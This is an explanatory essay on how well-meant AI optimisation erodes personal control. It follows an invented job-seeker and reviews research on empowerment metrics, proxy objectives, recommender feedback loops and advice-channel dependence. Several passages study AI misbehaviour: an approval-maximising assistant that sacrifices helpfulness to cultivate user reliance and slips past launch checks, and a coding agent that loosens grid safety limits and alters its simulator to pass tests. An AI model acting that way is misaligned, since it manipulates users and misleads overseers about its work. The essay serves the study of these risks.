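# How well-meant AI optimisation can reduce people's control over their own lives, and why the loss is hard to notice

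## What control over one's life means and how it can be measured

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now influence many ordinary decisions about people's lives, such as which job advertisements they see, whether an employer reads their application and what rent a landlord asks. Researchers call it disempowerment, or loss of control, when people become less able to direct their own affairs as such systems spread. This can happen even when the systems work as their makers intended and nobody wishes anyone ill, although much of the writing on the subject concerns hostile or runaway machines. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, treats "loss of human agency and autonomy" as a separate risk.

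Rosa, an invented example, is 58, rents a flat and is looking for work. She uses an AI assistant to write job applications and plan her week, a health app that her doctor recommended, and a news feed on her phone. The employers she applies to use software to screen applicants, and the company that owns her building uses software to set her rent. Nobody who built or runs these systems has anything against her, and most of them have never heard of her.

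### Objectives, proxies and benign systems

All five systems optimise. To optimise is to choose actions, or adjust a system, so that a chosen score goes up. A system's objective is what it works towards. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) adopts a definition of AI from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development that allows for implicit as well as explicit objectives, so a system can have an objective that nobody wrote down.

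The score is usually a proxy objective, a measurable quantity that stands in for what people want but leaves some of it out. Rosa's news feed can't measure whether an article was worth her evening, so its operator sets it to maximise clicks and time spent reading. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) point to such feeds as fairly simple systems that already steer people into scrolling for longer than they meant to.

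A benign system is one whose designers, operators and learned objective include no aim to harm or dominate the people it affects. This standard is easy to meet because it does not require the system to serve those people's interests. Rosa's landlord wants more rent, which is against her interest, but the pricing software is still benign. The definition includes the learned objective because training can give a system an aim that its designers did not choose. If that aim were hostile, the system would not be benign, even if its designers meant well.

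### Setting goals and getting them

Chin and colleagues argue that writers on loss of control rarely explain what control is. They define it as the ability to set goals and achieve them, if certain conditions hold. The goals have to be plausibly within reach, and achieving them has to take more than luck, so nobody controls a lottery win. Nobody controls the sunrise either, because it happens whatever people do. Power over other people or machines matters only as far as it helps someone do what they want. They give the example of a farmer who has a great harvest but still goes hungry because he cannot cook.

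They then name four requirements, drawing largely on cybernetics, the study of regulation and feedback.

To have control over her life, Rosa must be able to set goals and reset them. One of the paper's examples is a job applicant who, after enough failures, drops the goal of getting a job and claims benefits or retires early. Rosa, at 58, faces the same choice. Either option is compatible with control, as long as she is able to choose it and later change her mind.

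She needs a working loop of sensing, deciding and acting, in which she reads advertisements, picks some, applies, and learns from the replies. If the screening software drops her application and nobody writes back, the loop breaks at the sensing step. She cannot tell whether the problem is her age, the layout of her CV or the state of the market, so she has learned nothing that would improve her next decision.

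Control also requires capacity, meaning enough possible responses to meet whatever disturbances arise. The cybernetician W. Ross Ashby called this requisite variety. A heating system that copes in autumn may fail in a blizzard. Similarly, Rosa may cope until her rent rises in the month her savings run out. Chin and colleagues distinguish what a system can do from what it will do in practice, and the distinction also applies to people. Rosa may have the right to contest the increase but never use it because she doesn't know how.

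The last requirement is that anything acting on Rosa's behalf serves her goals. Rosa wants to get through a full shift without knee pain, and her health app counts steps. On most days, walking more helps. On a bad day, the app prompts her to take a walk that leaves her unable to work the next morning. Chin and colleagues call this misalignment between a subsystem and a higher-level goal, and they list proxies among its causes.

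Control in this sense comes in degrees, and a person can have it at one level but not another. A shepherd with a dog, for example, controls the flock without directing any single sheep. Sturgeon and colleagues, by contrast, define human agency as the capacity to deliberately shape one's future by acting, though they concede that no definition will fit everyone's sense of the word. Some researchers ask whether a person's beliefs, values and actions have become distorted, and republican political philosophers hold that anyone under another's unchecked power is unfree even if that power is never used. The practical advantage of "setting and getting" is that one can check, goal by goal, whether Rosa still manages hers.

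### Counting control in bits

For the getting half, information theory offers a number. Empowerment is how much a person's own actions determine what happens next, measured in bits. Formally it is the mutual information between her actions A and the later state of the world S:

I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

H(S) is an observer's uncertainty about the outcome before learning what Rosa did, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If learning her action greatly reduces this uncertainty, the action made a difference to the outcome.

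Suppose Rosa has time for one application this week and can send it to a library, a pharmacy, a school kitchen or a warehouse. Each application leads to an interview only at that place. If she is equally likely to pick any of them, an observer predicting where she will interview starts with four equally likely outcomes, or log₂ 4 = 2 bits of uncertainty. Learning which application she sent removes all of that uncertainty, so her empowerment is 2 − 0 = 2 bits.

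Now the library and the pharmacy adopt the same screening tool, and Rosa gets the same form rejection from either. The kitchen and the warehouse hand their recruitment to one agency, which invites her to the same interview whether she applies to one or the other. She still has four actions, but they lead to only two outcomes, with two actions leading to each. H(S) is now 1 bit, and so is her empowerment. She has lost half of it, although she can still send every application she could send before. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives the general rule that, in cases without chance, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable courses of events.

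Suppose a recruitment platform ignores what Rosa sends and gives her one of the four original interviews at random each week. Each interview still occurs about one week in four, as it did when she picked evenly among them, so H(S) is back to 2 bits. But H(S | A) is also 2 bits, because knowing her choice doesn't help an observer predict the result, and her empowerment is therefore zero. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, give this as a reason to prefer empowerment to measures that record only whether a state remains reachable, which would not change here.

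Yang and colleagues define disempowerment as a person's empowerment under a reference arrangement minus her empowerment with the system in place. Every claim of loss therefore needs a counterfactual, or an account of what would have happened otherwise, and the result can depend on which one an analyst picks. Rosa has lost a bit of empowerment if the comparison is with employers who read every letter, but she may have lost none if it is with employers who threw half the letters away unread.

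Researchers also differ over which choices go into the formula. The standard version, set out in *Empowerment* (2013), takes the maximum over all the ways a person might choose, and counts only effects she can perceive. Yang and colleagues use the choices people (simulated ones, in their experiments) actually make. If Rosa only ever applies to libraries, her choices do not vary and so carry no information, and she has 0 bits under this version but 2 bits under the standard one. The maximum seems the better guide to whether she could live otherwise, but it is harder to establish because it depends on choices she never made.

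A more serious weakness is that empowerment, measured in bits, includes influence over things nobody cares about. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues construct a case with four possible goals, three time steps and two assistants. One assistant blocks all four goals but lets the person play with seven useless switches. The person has eight options at each step (flip one of the seven, or leave them alone), so empowerment is 3 × log₂ 8 = 9 bits. The other assistant freezes the switches and lets the person reach whichever goal they pursue, which gives only about 3.7 bits. A designer who ranked the two by empowerment would choose the assistant that blocks every goal.

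Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also examine an alternative measure from Heitzig and Potham, which combines how likely a person would be to reach each goal she might hold, if she tried. The useless switches add nothing to this measure. However, it requires a list of candidate goals, and whoever draws up the list decides what counts. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues do not claim that either measure would be safe as the objective of an AI system.

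Both measures also miss the other half of control, which is setting one's own goals. If months of reading her news feed persuade Rosa that nobody hires people at 58, and she stops wanting a job, her four applications would still lead to four interviews. The number of bits would be unchanged, even though she would no longer want any of the interviews.

### Changes that can look like a loss of control

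The definition in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* covers delegating key decisions, feeling disempowered, losing the ability to shape a fulfilling life, and becoming "cognitively enfeebled". These can happen separately, and it matters for Rosa which has happened.

Someone can lose control and be no worse off. If the assistant signed a lease for Rosa without asking her and the flat turned out to be lovely, she would be better off despite having less control. Chin and colleagues make the same point with a broken thermostat, which does not by itself make anyone cold. Still, control and welfare tend to go together. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) cites experiments in which people working on a control task associated low empowerment with frustration, and performed better when their empowerment was high. Unhappiness can therefore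 suggest that someone has lost control, but it doesn't measure how much they have lost.

People can defer to a system voluntarily without losing control. If Rosa asks the assistant to pick her train every time and can stop when she wants, she has lost nothing, even though her reliance (the share of her choices that follow a system's advice) is 100% for trains. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) cites work by Adam and colleagues suggesting that users feel more in control when they begin the delegation themselves, and that they may resist when the software begins it. This is evidence about how much control people feel they have, which may differ from how much they actually have.

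A change in someone's behaviour is even weaker evidence that they have lost control. If a travel app reports a closed road and Rosa takes another bus, the app has changed what she did, but it has also helped her get to her interview.

Lost skill is the hardest of these to judge. In *Britannia Rule the Waves* (2017), a school lesson on navigation, pupils discuss what a sailor must know to find a ship's position from the sky: some mathematics, latitude and longitude, and how to measure the angles of celestial objects. They then discuss what satellite navigation requires, and the suggested answer is "very little". Hardly anyone who lacks the old skill has less control over where they go. The loss matters only if the replacement fails at a bad moment. *Pulsar Navigation in the Solar System* (2008) notes that celestial navigation still has defenders because it needs no ground equipment and an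 enemy cannot jam it. A naval officer therefore has a reason to keep a sextant that Rosa, on her way across town, does not have.

### When delegation counts as a loss

Many people would reasonably object to worrying about delegation, since handing over chores gives them time for what they care about. Chin and colleagues themselves observe that few people can still light a fire by rubbing sticks together, and that matches have made people better at lighting fires. They also borrow the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci's idea of a "control paradox", in which giving up some control at a lower level secures more at a higher one. If the assistant writes Rosa's cover letters and she spends the evenings learning bookkeeping, she has more control over her life than before.

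People also seem to want more control over some tasks than others. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI, covering 45 tasks in nine areas of life. Respondents were more willing to hand over communication and travel tasks than health or professional ones. When answering in their own words, they often wanted the AI to do much of the work while they kept oversight or the final say. Because the scenarios were imagined, the answers show what control people would like to keep, but not whether they keep it once an agent is running.

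The objection is probably right about most chores. Delegating one counts as a loss only if, compared with a stated alternative, it leaves Rosa less able to set some goal she cares about beyond the chore itself, or less likely to achieve it. If the letters bring her the same interviews and a free evening, there is no loss, even if her own writing gets worse. Her worse writing becomes a loss if employers begin to discard letters in the assistant's style and she can no longer write a good one herself. Chin and colleagues set a similar condition for harmless delegation, that the delegate is reliable and that people need the skill it displaces only in limited contexts.

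Control also depends on being able to change one's mind. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) places the existential concern for humankind at the point where people permanently lose the means to revise objectives, rules and authority. The threshold should be lower for one person, since a year without those means is long enough to lose a tenancy. According to *When History Overrides Intent* (2026), having the final say over an AI's output does not by itself establish control, and the paper looks instead at whether users can revise an earlier direction. Suppose Rosa told her assistant in March that she wanted warehouse work. If it still interprets every request on that basis in June, most of the decision has been made before she presses "send".

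The defence of delegation also covers only what Rosa chose to delegate. She chose the assistant, the health app and, more or less, the feed. She never asked for software to sort her applications or price her flat. She cannot opt out of either, and neither frees up her evenings.

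## What optimisation does to the things its objective leaves out

The scores behind the systems in Rosa's life omit most of what she cares about. An omission starts to harm her only when the things a score counts compete with the things it leaves out for something limited, such as her time, money or attention.

An optimiser keeps the changes that raise its score and drops the rest. Once it has found the improvements that harm nothing else, every further gain has to make something else worse. That harm lowers the score only if the score includes the thing harmed. Otherwise the change looks like pure gain and the optimiser keeps it, so something the score leaves out can disappear without anyone wanting it to.

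### Ten hours and one score

Suppose Rosa has ten free hours a week, which she splits between her news feed and a bookkeeping course. The feed's operator measures her reading time, x, but not her study time, y. Rosa values both, and the first hour of either is worth more to her than the tenth. A simple formula for the total value she gets is √x + √y.

| Reading (x, the score) | Study (y) | Value to Rosa (√x + √y) |
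|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 8 hours | 4.24 |
| 5 hours | 5 hours | 4.47 |
| 8 hours | 2 hours | 4.24 |
| 10 hours | 0 hours | 3.16 |

Rosa benefits when her reading rises from two hours to five, perhaps because she hears about a job fair. Past five hours, she loses more from missed study with each extra hour than she gains from reading. At eight hours she is back where she started, and at ten she has lost about a quarter of the value she began with. The operator sees only a score that rises from 2 to 5, 8 and then 10, which doesn't show when Rosa's gains turned into losses. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim at it.

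The formula measures how well off Rosa is, but losing the study time it leaves out also reduces her control over her life, because she needs that time to finish her course. She might finish by summer if she had five hours a week to study, but she can't finish without any.

### The incomplete-objective theorem

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) formalised this pattern as a theorem in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, an AI system acts on behalf of a principal (a user, designer or company). The principal cares about L attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. A constraint limits the attributes jointly, so beyond some point more of one means less of another. Each attribute has a floor, the lowest level it can reach. The system's score covers only J of the attributes, where J is smaller than L, and the system changes the world step by step to maximise that score.

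If this process settles, every attribute missing from the score ends at its lowest possible value. If Rosa were still studying for one hour a week, the system could score higher by shifting part of that hour to reading, so the process would not have settled. The same argument works for any omitted attribute and any method of optimisation.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that ending at the floor need not be a disaster, because the floor may be tolerable. Their main result gives two conditions under which the principal's utility eventually falls below any given level. The first is that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Formally, for every utility level u, the set of feasible states with utility of at least u is compact, meaning closed and bounded. Diminishing returns tend to produce this, since each extra unit of a counted good adds less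 utility for the resources it takes. The second is that some omitted attribute has a low enough floor. Rosa's study time can't go below zero, which is why her loss stops at 3.16. Money has a much lower floor, because someone who has spent her savings can go into debt.

They illustrate the model with a content feed whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The feed's value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The best possible feed has 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the designers score only revenue and engagement quality, and the other two fall to zero, the total can't exceed about 14. In their simulation, the feed's value rose at first, levelled off and then fell, whichever two attributes they put in the score.

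The theorem assumes a fixed score and optimisation that continues to the limit. Real feeds compete with sleep, work and other apps, so no operator gets all ten hours. The theorem also concerns losses to the principal, who is often not Rosa. When software maximises rental income, its score may include everything her landlord wants from it. But the score leaves out her savings, which draw on the same money as the rent, so the argument still applies to her.

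### When the score leaves nothing out

Neth argued that the theorem covers too narrow a range of proxies. A score might include everything people care about and be wrong only about how much each thing matters. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) addresses this criticism by showing that such a score can also lead to a bad outcome. An outcome is efficient if nobody can get more of one good without giving up some of another. If any efficient outcome is bad for people, some score that counts everything they care about still leads to it.

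Even a 1% error in the feed's score can put all ten of Rosa's hours into reading. Suppose the score is 1.01x + y, which counts both reading and study but gives reading 1% more weight. Five hours of each scores 10.05, and ten hours of reading scores 10.1. The optimiser therefore selects ten hours of reading, and Rosa ends up at 3.16, as she did when the score left out her course.

However, the shape of the score matters as much as the weights. If the score is 1.01√x + √y, which has the same diminishing returns as Rosa's own values, the optimiser stops at about five hours and three minutes of reading, and she loses almost nothing. Cross and colleagues prove that harmful scores exist, but say they have not shown how likely training is to produce one.

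A score can also go wrong by rewarding a step towards a goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives a case in which even a small reward for such a step stops the system from ever moving past it. A recruitment platform, for example, might get a large reward when Rosa is hired and, reasonably, a small one for each application she sends, since applications lead to jobs. Once she has a job, she may not use the platform again for years. A system that maximises its average score could then do better by keeping her applying.

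### Changing the person

In the ten-hour example, Rosa's tastes stay the same while the feed changes how she spends her time. But her tastes can change too, partly because of what she reads. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, considered a recommender whose score is how accurately it predicts clicks. That score can rise because the recommender makes better predictions or because it ends up with users who are easier to predict. They introduced the term auto-induced distributional shift for a change in an algorithm's inputs that its own behaviour causes. In a feed, moderate readers may leave, or the remaining readers may start to click on different things.

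Such shifts are sometimes the goal. A working collision alarm makes collisions rarer. A feed may also change people's minds by showing them good arguments. Krueger and colleagues were worried about shifts that raise a system's score in a way its designers did not intend.

Whether a system exploits this opportunity depends on how it learns. A simple learner corrects itself after each prediction, and those corrections don't account for how an article shown today could make the reader more predictable next month. The incentive exists but is, in the paper's term, hidden from the learner. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Learners whose users have become predictable tend to score well, so the outer loop copies them. This can happen without any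 learner planning to change its users, and without the designers changing how learners are scored.

The researchers built small test problems to see whether this happens. In one, a learner had to predict two random numbers that both averaged zero, so the best guess for each was zero. But guessing above 0.5 for one number made the other vary less in future. Learners without the outer loop almost never did this. With the outer loop and a large population, they often did, which made their current predictions worse but later ones easier.

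They then simulated a news site, using 20 learners in each of 20 trials. Showing a user an article always increased that user's interest in its topic, and users came back more often when the top article suited them better. With the outer loop, accuracy rose faster, and users' interests drifted sooner and further. The extra drift appeared only among learners with accuracy above 60%. Below that, the outer loop produced less drift than ordinary training, which suggests that only fairly capable systems learn to raise their score by changing users' interests. The researchers also tried moving learners between copies of the environment, so that no learner would benefit from changes it had caused in users. This worked in the small tests but not on the news site.

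The researchers built the drift into their simulation, so the results show which training methods exploit users whose tastes can change, but not how far real people's tastes change. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) comes closer to measuring that, with a field experiment on a large short-video platform. The platform wanted people to use it less late at night, so between 1 and 5 a.m. it ranked short videos of celebrities telling viewers to get some rest higher than it otherwise would have. During the campaign week, users who got this change had 14.75% higher late-night use and 2.18% higher total use than a randomly chosen control group. Their use stayed higher for weeks after the campaign ended.

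Luo and colleagues think this happened because the recommender had been showing some users too little celebrity content, learned from their responses to the campaign how much they liked it, and kept supplying similar videos. The experiment therefore supports the part of the earlier argument that says a recommender's choices affect users' behaviour, which then affects its later choices. It gives less support to the claim that recommenders change tastes, because on this explanation the system detected a taste people already had, though users may find it just as hard to stop watching and go to sleep.

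### What people click and what they say they want

Platforms rely on engagement, such as clicks, replies and viewing time, partly because they need something they can calculate for every post. *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* explains that an aim as broad as keeping users entertained is not enough to determine which post to show to which person next. Lerman (2026) argues in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* that relying on engagement favours quick, emotional reactions, because they are more frequent and easier to predict than considered judgements.

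In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested how far engagement differs from what people say they want. In February 2023 they recruited 806 US users of Twitter (now X). A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown each person, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets, mixed together in random order, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

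Overall, people rated the tweets chosen by the engagement ranking slightly higher, by 0.06 standard deviations (a measure of how widely ratings usually vary), but they rated the political tweets it chose 0.18 standard deviations lower. Tweets chosen by the ranking also expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents, by 0.24. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with engagement ranking than with tweets in date order.

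This is good evidence that engagement is a poor guide to what people want from political content, and weaker evidence against engagement ranking as a whole. Participants slightly preferred the engagement-ranked tweets overall, which fits the idea that optimising a proxy can benefit people up to a point. The study can't show whether Twitter had passed that point, because it captured feeds at a single time. Participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey, and rating tweets one by one differs from scrolling past them.

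A later study, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), compared the feeds of 715 US users of X with their broader values. It collected the feeds in September and October 2024 and measured 19 basic values, such as caring and tradition, in the users and in the posts. Posts from the accounts people followed tended to match their own values (average correlation 0.30). But the values that the ranking amplified among those posts had a slight negative correlation with the users' own (−0.15). The mismatch was much larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the figure for Republicans was slightly positive.

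Epstein and colleagues suggest that replies may explain the mismatch. People mostly like and repost things that fit their values, but they also reply to posts to argue, and X's published code gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Suppose Rosa replies furiously to someone who says older workers should make way for the young. The ranking may then show her more posts of that kind. The researchers have not tested this explanation causally, and their data on individual engagement came from only 149 people. If this explanation is right, Rosa's choice of whom to follow, one of the few forms of control a feed offers, gives her less control over what she sees.

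### Adding the missing terms

Adding what a score leaves out can fix one problem but may make another worse. Milli and colleagues tried a version of this with about twenty tweets per person, re-ranking them by whether the person said they wanted to see more like them. The new lists were less angry and less partisan than the engagement ranking. However, most of the improvement came from dropping tweets by the reader's political opponents, so readers would see less from the other side. Hostility towards those opponents stayed at about the same level.

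Platforms also have practical reasons to be slow to add survey answers to their rankings. They have far fewer survey answers than clicks, and they earn more from advertisements when people stay longer. But Milli and colleagues report that some companies have added survey answers and kept more of their users as a result, so doing this does not always conflict with profit.

It may be impossible to write an objective that leaves nothing out. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares AI objectives with contracts, which lawyers and economists have long regarded as incomplete, and treats the gaps as a fundamental problem that better engineering alone won't remove. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) adds that a trained system does not fully satisfy even the objective its designers wrote down, so writing a complete one would not be enough.

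Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, accept that designers can usually correct any one failure once they have seen it, but argue that a very capable system has too many possible failures for anyone to list and forbid in advance. In their example, a coding agent manages the software for an electricity grid and is scored on having few outages and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes.

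Marklund and colleagues also estimate how much information about what people want a score would need to contain to be safe. They measure this in bits of mutual information, the same quantity that defines empowerment, and conclude that the amount would be impractically large. The proof applies to extremely capable systems with fixed scores that depend only on outcomes, so little follows from it about a news feed. They also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Even with a very crude score, some limited amount of optimisation leaves people better off than none. Rosa's feed, for example, was useful at five hours. But it is hard to know when to stop, and the score doesn't provide that information. Cross and colleagues favour systems that limit optimisation by design, such as quantilizers, which choose from a top fraction of the available actions instead of always taking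 the best one.

### Updating the score

Designers can also correct the score as they go, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examined two ways to do this. One is to require the system to leave everything outside its score unchanged. Any rise in the score is then a real gain, provided the score values the counted things correctly. But the designers would need a way to protect things they have not listed, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge is hard. The requirement can also rule out useful changes. If Rosa starts with two hours of reading and eight of study, all ten hours are in use, so a feed that must not change her study time can't help her reach the better split of five and five.

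The other way is to review the score at regular intervals and count whatever currently adds most value for the resources it uses. At two hours of reading, a little more reading is worth about twice as much to Rosa as the same amount of study, so a designer should reward reading until she reaches five hours, when the two are worth the same. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that repeated updates of this kind keep making things better if the system doesn't waste what it takes from the omitted goods, changes things slowly compared with the time between reviews, and doesn't get in the way of people who want to change the score. If designers can't rule out waste, the only safe policy in the model is to switch the system off immediately.

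The condition about speed is easy to fail. Suppose the feed takes Rosa from two hours of reading to eight before anyone reviews it. Her value is 4.24, the same as at the start, so a designer who compares the two dates would conclude that the feed had made no difference to her, missing both the gain and the loss that cancelled it. Even more frequent reviews wouldn't help a designer who looks only at reading time, because they would just show the score rising in smaller steps.

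Asking Rosa how she wants to spend her time would supply the missing information, unless the feed has already changed her answer. Krueger and colleagues point out that any system that learns from human feedback, including approval ratings, might improve its results by making people's preferences easier to satisfy. If Rosa loses interest in bookkeeping after months of reading the feed, she may tell a survey that ten hours a week on it suits her. The designer cannot tell from that answer alone whether the feed has adapted to her preferences or changed them.

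## How useful advice turns into dependence

An assistant that only gives advice seems to leave Rosa in charge, because she can ignore the advice. Researchers have long considered a similar idea for far more powerful systems. They reason that even a badly designed AI can't do much harm if it can only answer questions. They call such a system an oracle, and call restricting it in this way "boxing". The usual worry is that people act on the oracle's answers, so it still affects the world through them.

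Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, modelled this worry mathematically. He points out that Rosa can ignore any one piece of advice, but that her habit of following advice can grow over hundreds of exchanges. His example is driving directions. Suppose Rosa asks her assistant how to drive to her interviews. It is usually right, so she stops checking. A year later she follows it turn by turn and couldn't find the route alone. She still wants to reach the same places, but she has lost the habit of overruling the assistant.

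### How reliance grows

The model divides Rosa's behaviour into two parts. In a share ε of cases she does what the assistant advises, and in the rest she does what she would have done anyway. If ε is 0.2, she takes the assistant's route on one trip in five and her own route on the other four. So ε is her reliance, and each message can change it:

ε(t+1) = (1 − δ)ε(t) + η(1 − ε(t))

Here t counts rounds, with one message in each. The symbol η measures how strongly a message builds reliance. A message that flatters Rosa for trusting the assistant, or discourages her from checking a map, would have a high η. The term 1 − ε(t) is the share of trips on which she still goes her own way, so reliance grows more slowly as that share shrinks. The symbol δ is the rate at which reliance fades as she returns to her old routes.

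Suppose Rosa's reliance, ε, is 0.2, η is 0.1 and δ is 0.05. In one round, she keeps 95% of her existing reliance, which is 0.19, and adds a tenth of the remaining 0.8, which is 0.08, so her reliance rises to 0.27. If every message builds reliance at this rate, ε approaches η/(η + δ), or two thirds, where the amount she adds each round equals the amount that fades. If the messages stop building reliance, ε falls by 5% a round.

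Oberman measures Rosa's loss by how much she could still be sure of achieving, judged by her original goals, whatever the assistant advised. In his simplest example, a person repeatedly chooses between a hard task she values, worth 1, and an easy alternative, worth 0. For Rosa, the hard task might be an evening studying bookkeeping and the alternative an evening off. Without the assistant, she would always study. If it always recommends the evening off and she follows that advice on a fraction ε of evenings, the average value she gets per evening falls from 1 to 1 − ε.

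If an assistant always recommended studying, she would lose nothing in practice. The model still assigns her a loss of ε, because she would lose that much if the advice changed for the worse. Oberman takes this from the republican view of freedom, in which power over someone reduces their freedom even if it is never used. This standard is stricter than the one applied to Rosa's trains, where being able to stop was enough. But someone who no longer checks the advice may not know when to stop following it, so the stricter standard is useful for advice she can't easily judge.

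### When building reliance pays

Suppose the assistant's score is the approval Rosa gives each message. In each round, it can send the most helpful answer or a slightly less helpful message that makes her more reliant. Oberman calls the second option cultivation. It lowers the assistant's approval by c in that round. But he assumes that a reliant user questions the assistant less and rates the same answer more highly, which adds α × ε to its approval in every round. Cultivation therefore gives up some approval now for more later. Oberman compares it to a firm that charges low prices to win customers who will later find it costly to leave.

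Whether the investment is worthwhile depends on how much later approval counts. The model represents this with a number γ between 0 and 1, which can be thought of as patience. Approval in the next round counts γ times as much as approval now, approval in the round after that counts γ² times as much, and so on. One extra point of approval in every later round is therefore worth γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ/(1 − γ) points of approval now.

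In Oberman's main numerical example, α is 1, c is 0.1, η is 0.01 and δ is 0, so reliance never fades. If Rosa starts with no reliance, the first cultivating message costs 0.1 and raises ε by 0.01 for good. It therefore brings in an extra 0.01 of approval in every later round. The message breaks even when the value of that extra approval equals its cost:

0.01 × γ/(1 − γ) = 0.1

This gives γ/(1 − γ) = 10, so γ = 10/11, or about 0.909. At or below this threshold, an assistant that maximises approval does best by always giving the most helpful answer. Above it, the assistant does better by building reliance first.

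At a patience of 0.95, a point in every later round is worth 0.95/0.05 = 19 points now. The first cultivating message therefore gains 0.19 points and loses 0.1. Later messages gain less, because at reliance ε each adds only 0.01 × (1 − ε). Cultivation stops being worthwhile when 0.19 × (1 − ε) = 0.1, at ε ≈ 0.474.

Each cultivating message leaves Rosa with 99% of her remaining independence, so after k messages she has 0.99ᵏ of her original independence. Cultivation continues until this fraction falls to 1 − 0.474, or about 0.526. It is 0.531 after 63 messages and drops just below the threshold after the 64th. Under the best plan, the assistant sends all 64 messages at the start, because reliance gained early brings benefits for longer, and then gives only the most helpful answers. From then on, Rosa follows the assistant's advice in about 47% of her decisions.

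| Patience (γ) | Present value of one extra point in every later round | Reliance at which cultivation stops paying | Cultivating messages, starting from zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 9 | Never pays | 0 |
| 0.95 | 19 | 0.474 | 64 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 0.899 | 229 |

In this calculation, the assistant is scored on Rosa's approval, not on controlling her. But influence over her helps raise the score, so the assistant builds influence first. Oberman likens this to acquiring resources.

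### Why a launch check misses the growth

Suppose a developer tests the assistant before launch and finds that new users ignore it, so ε is zero. The developer also sets a rule that no single message may change a user's behaviour by more than her current reliance allows. Oberman proves that every message automatically satisfies this rule. If Rosa follows the assistant on one trip in five, no message can change more than a fifth of her behaviour. When her reliance rises to 0.474, so does the limit, and the messages still satisfy the rule.

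Looking for harmful advice may not help either. A message can make Rosa more reliant even if it recommends what she was already going to do, for instance by praising her for asking before she takes her usual road. A reviewer who checked whether each message changed her route would find nothing wrong with this one.

A stricter limit on initial reliance doesn't solve the problem, because the final level depends on how long the relationship lasts and how much future approval counts. Oberman shows that for any loss short of total, an assistant that gives enough weight to future approval will take the user past it, whatever her reliance was at launch. This limits what a launch check can guarantee in the worst case, but many assistants might pass such a check and never cultivate reliance.

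### What caps and resets can do

Oberman considers two safeguards that act after launch. One is a cap on influence that the assistant's messages can't change. With a cap of 0.2, Rosa would still decide for herself at least 80% of the time, and in the bookkeeping example she could lose at most 0.2 per round. The model assumes the cap holds, but in practice someone would have to measure her reliance and intervene when it reached the cap. A cap would block good advice as well as bad, and the assistant would still gain from building reliance up to the limit.

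The general guarantee from a cap is also weaker than it sounds. Oberman proves that with a cap of ε̄, the value Rosa can no longer secure is at most ε̄/(1 − γ)². He squares 1 − γ because one bad decision can spoil everything that follows. With a patience γ of 0.95, a cap of 0.2 gives a limit of 80, but the most she could ever lose is 20. The cap would have to be below 0.05 for the general formula to give a limit below 20, although a looser cap does help in simple cases like the bookkeeping example.

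The other safeguard is to reset the assistant's memory at regular intervals, which in the model returns reliance to zero. A reset removes the incentive to cultivate reliance if it comes before the extra approval gained outweighs the initial loss. In a 15-round session at patience 0.95, a cultivating message in the first round can bring in extra approval in the 14 later rounds. That approval is worth 0.01 × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95¹⁴), or about 0.097, which is less than the 0.1 lost by sending the message. In a 16-round session it is worth about 0.102, so cultivating produces a net gain.

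The difference between 15 and 16 rounds is smaller than it looks. In the 16-round session only one cultivating message is worth sending, because sending one in the second round would again leave just 14 rounds to benefit from it. Rosa's reliance would reach 0.01 and then return to zero. Longer sessions leave time for more cultivating messages.

A more serious difficulty is that Rosa still remembers earlier sessions after the assistant's memory is wiped. If its directions were good last week, she may start the new session by following them again. Oberman considers users who still trust the assistant after a reset, and rapport that builds quickly within one session, and finds that a reset doesn't usefully limit influence in either case. A reset also erases context that users may value, such as a record of which employers Rosa has already tried.

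Neither safeguard restores options a person has already lost through the assistant's influence. Suppose Rosa gives up a cheap tenancy on its advice. Limiting its influence tomorrow, or deleting its memory of the conversation, won't get the flat back. Oberman proves the point with a world that has one good state and one bad state that nobody can leave. If an assistant capped at 5% influence keeps pushing a person towards the bad state, she has a 95% chance of avoiding it in any one round. After 60 rounds, the chance she is still in the good state is below 5%. This is why Oberman recommends putting such limits in place at launch instead of waiting for signs of trouble.

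### How well the model fits real assistants

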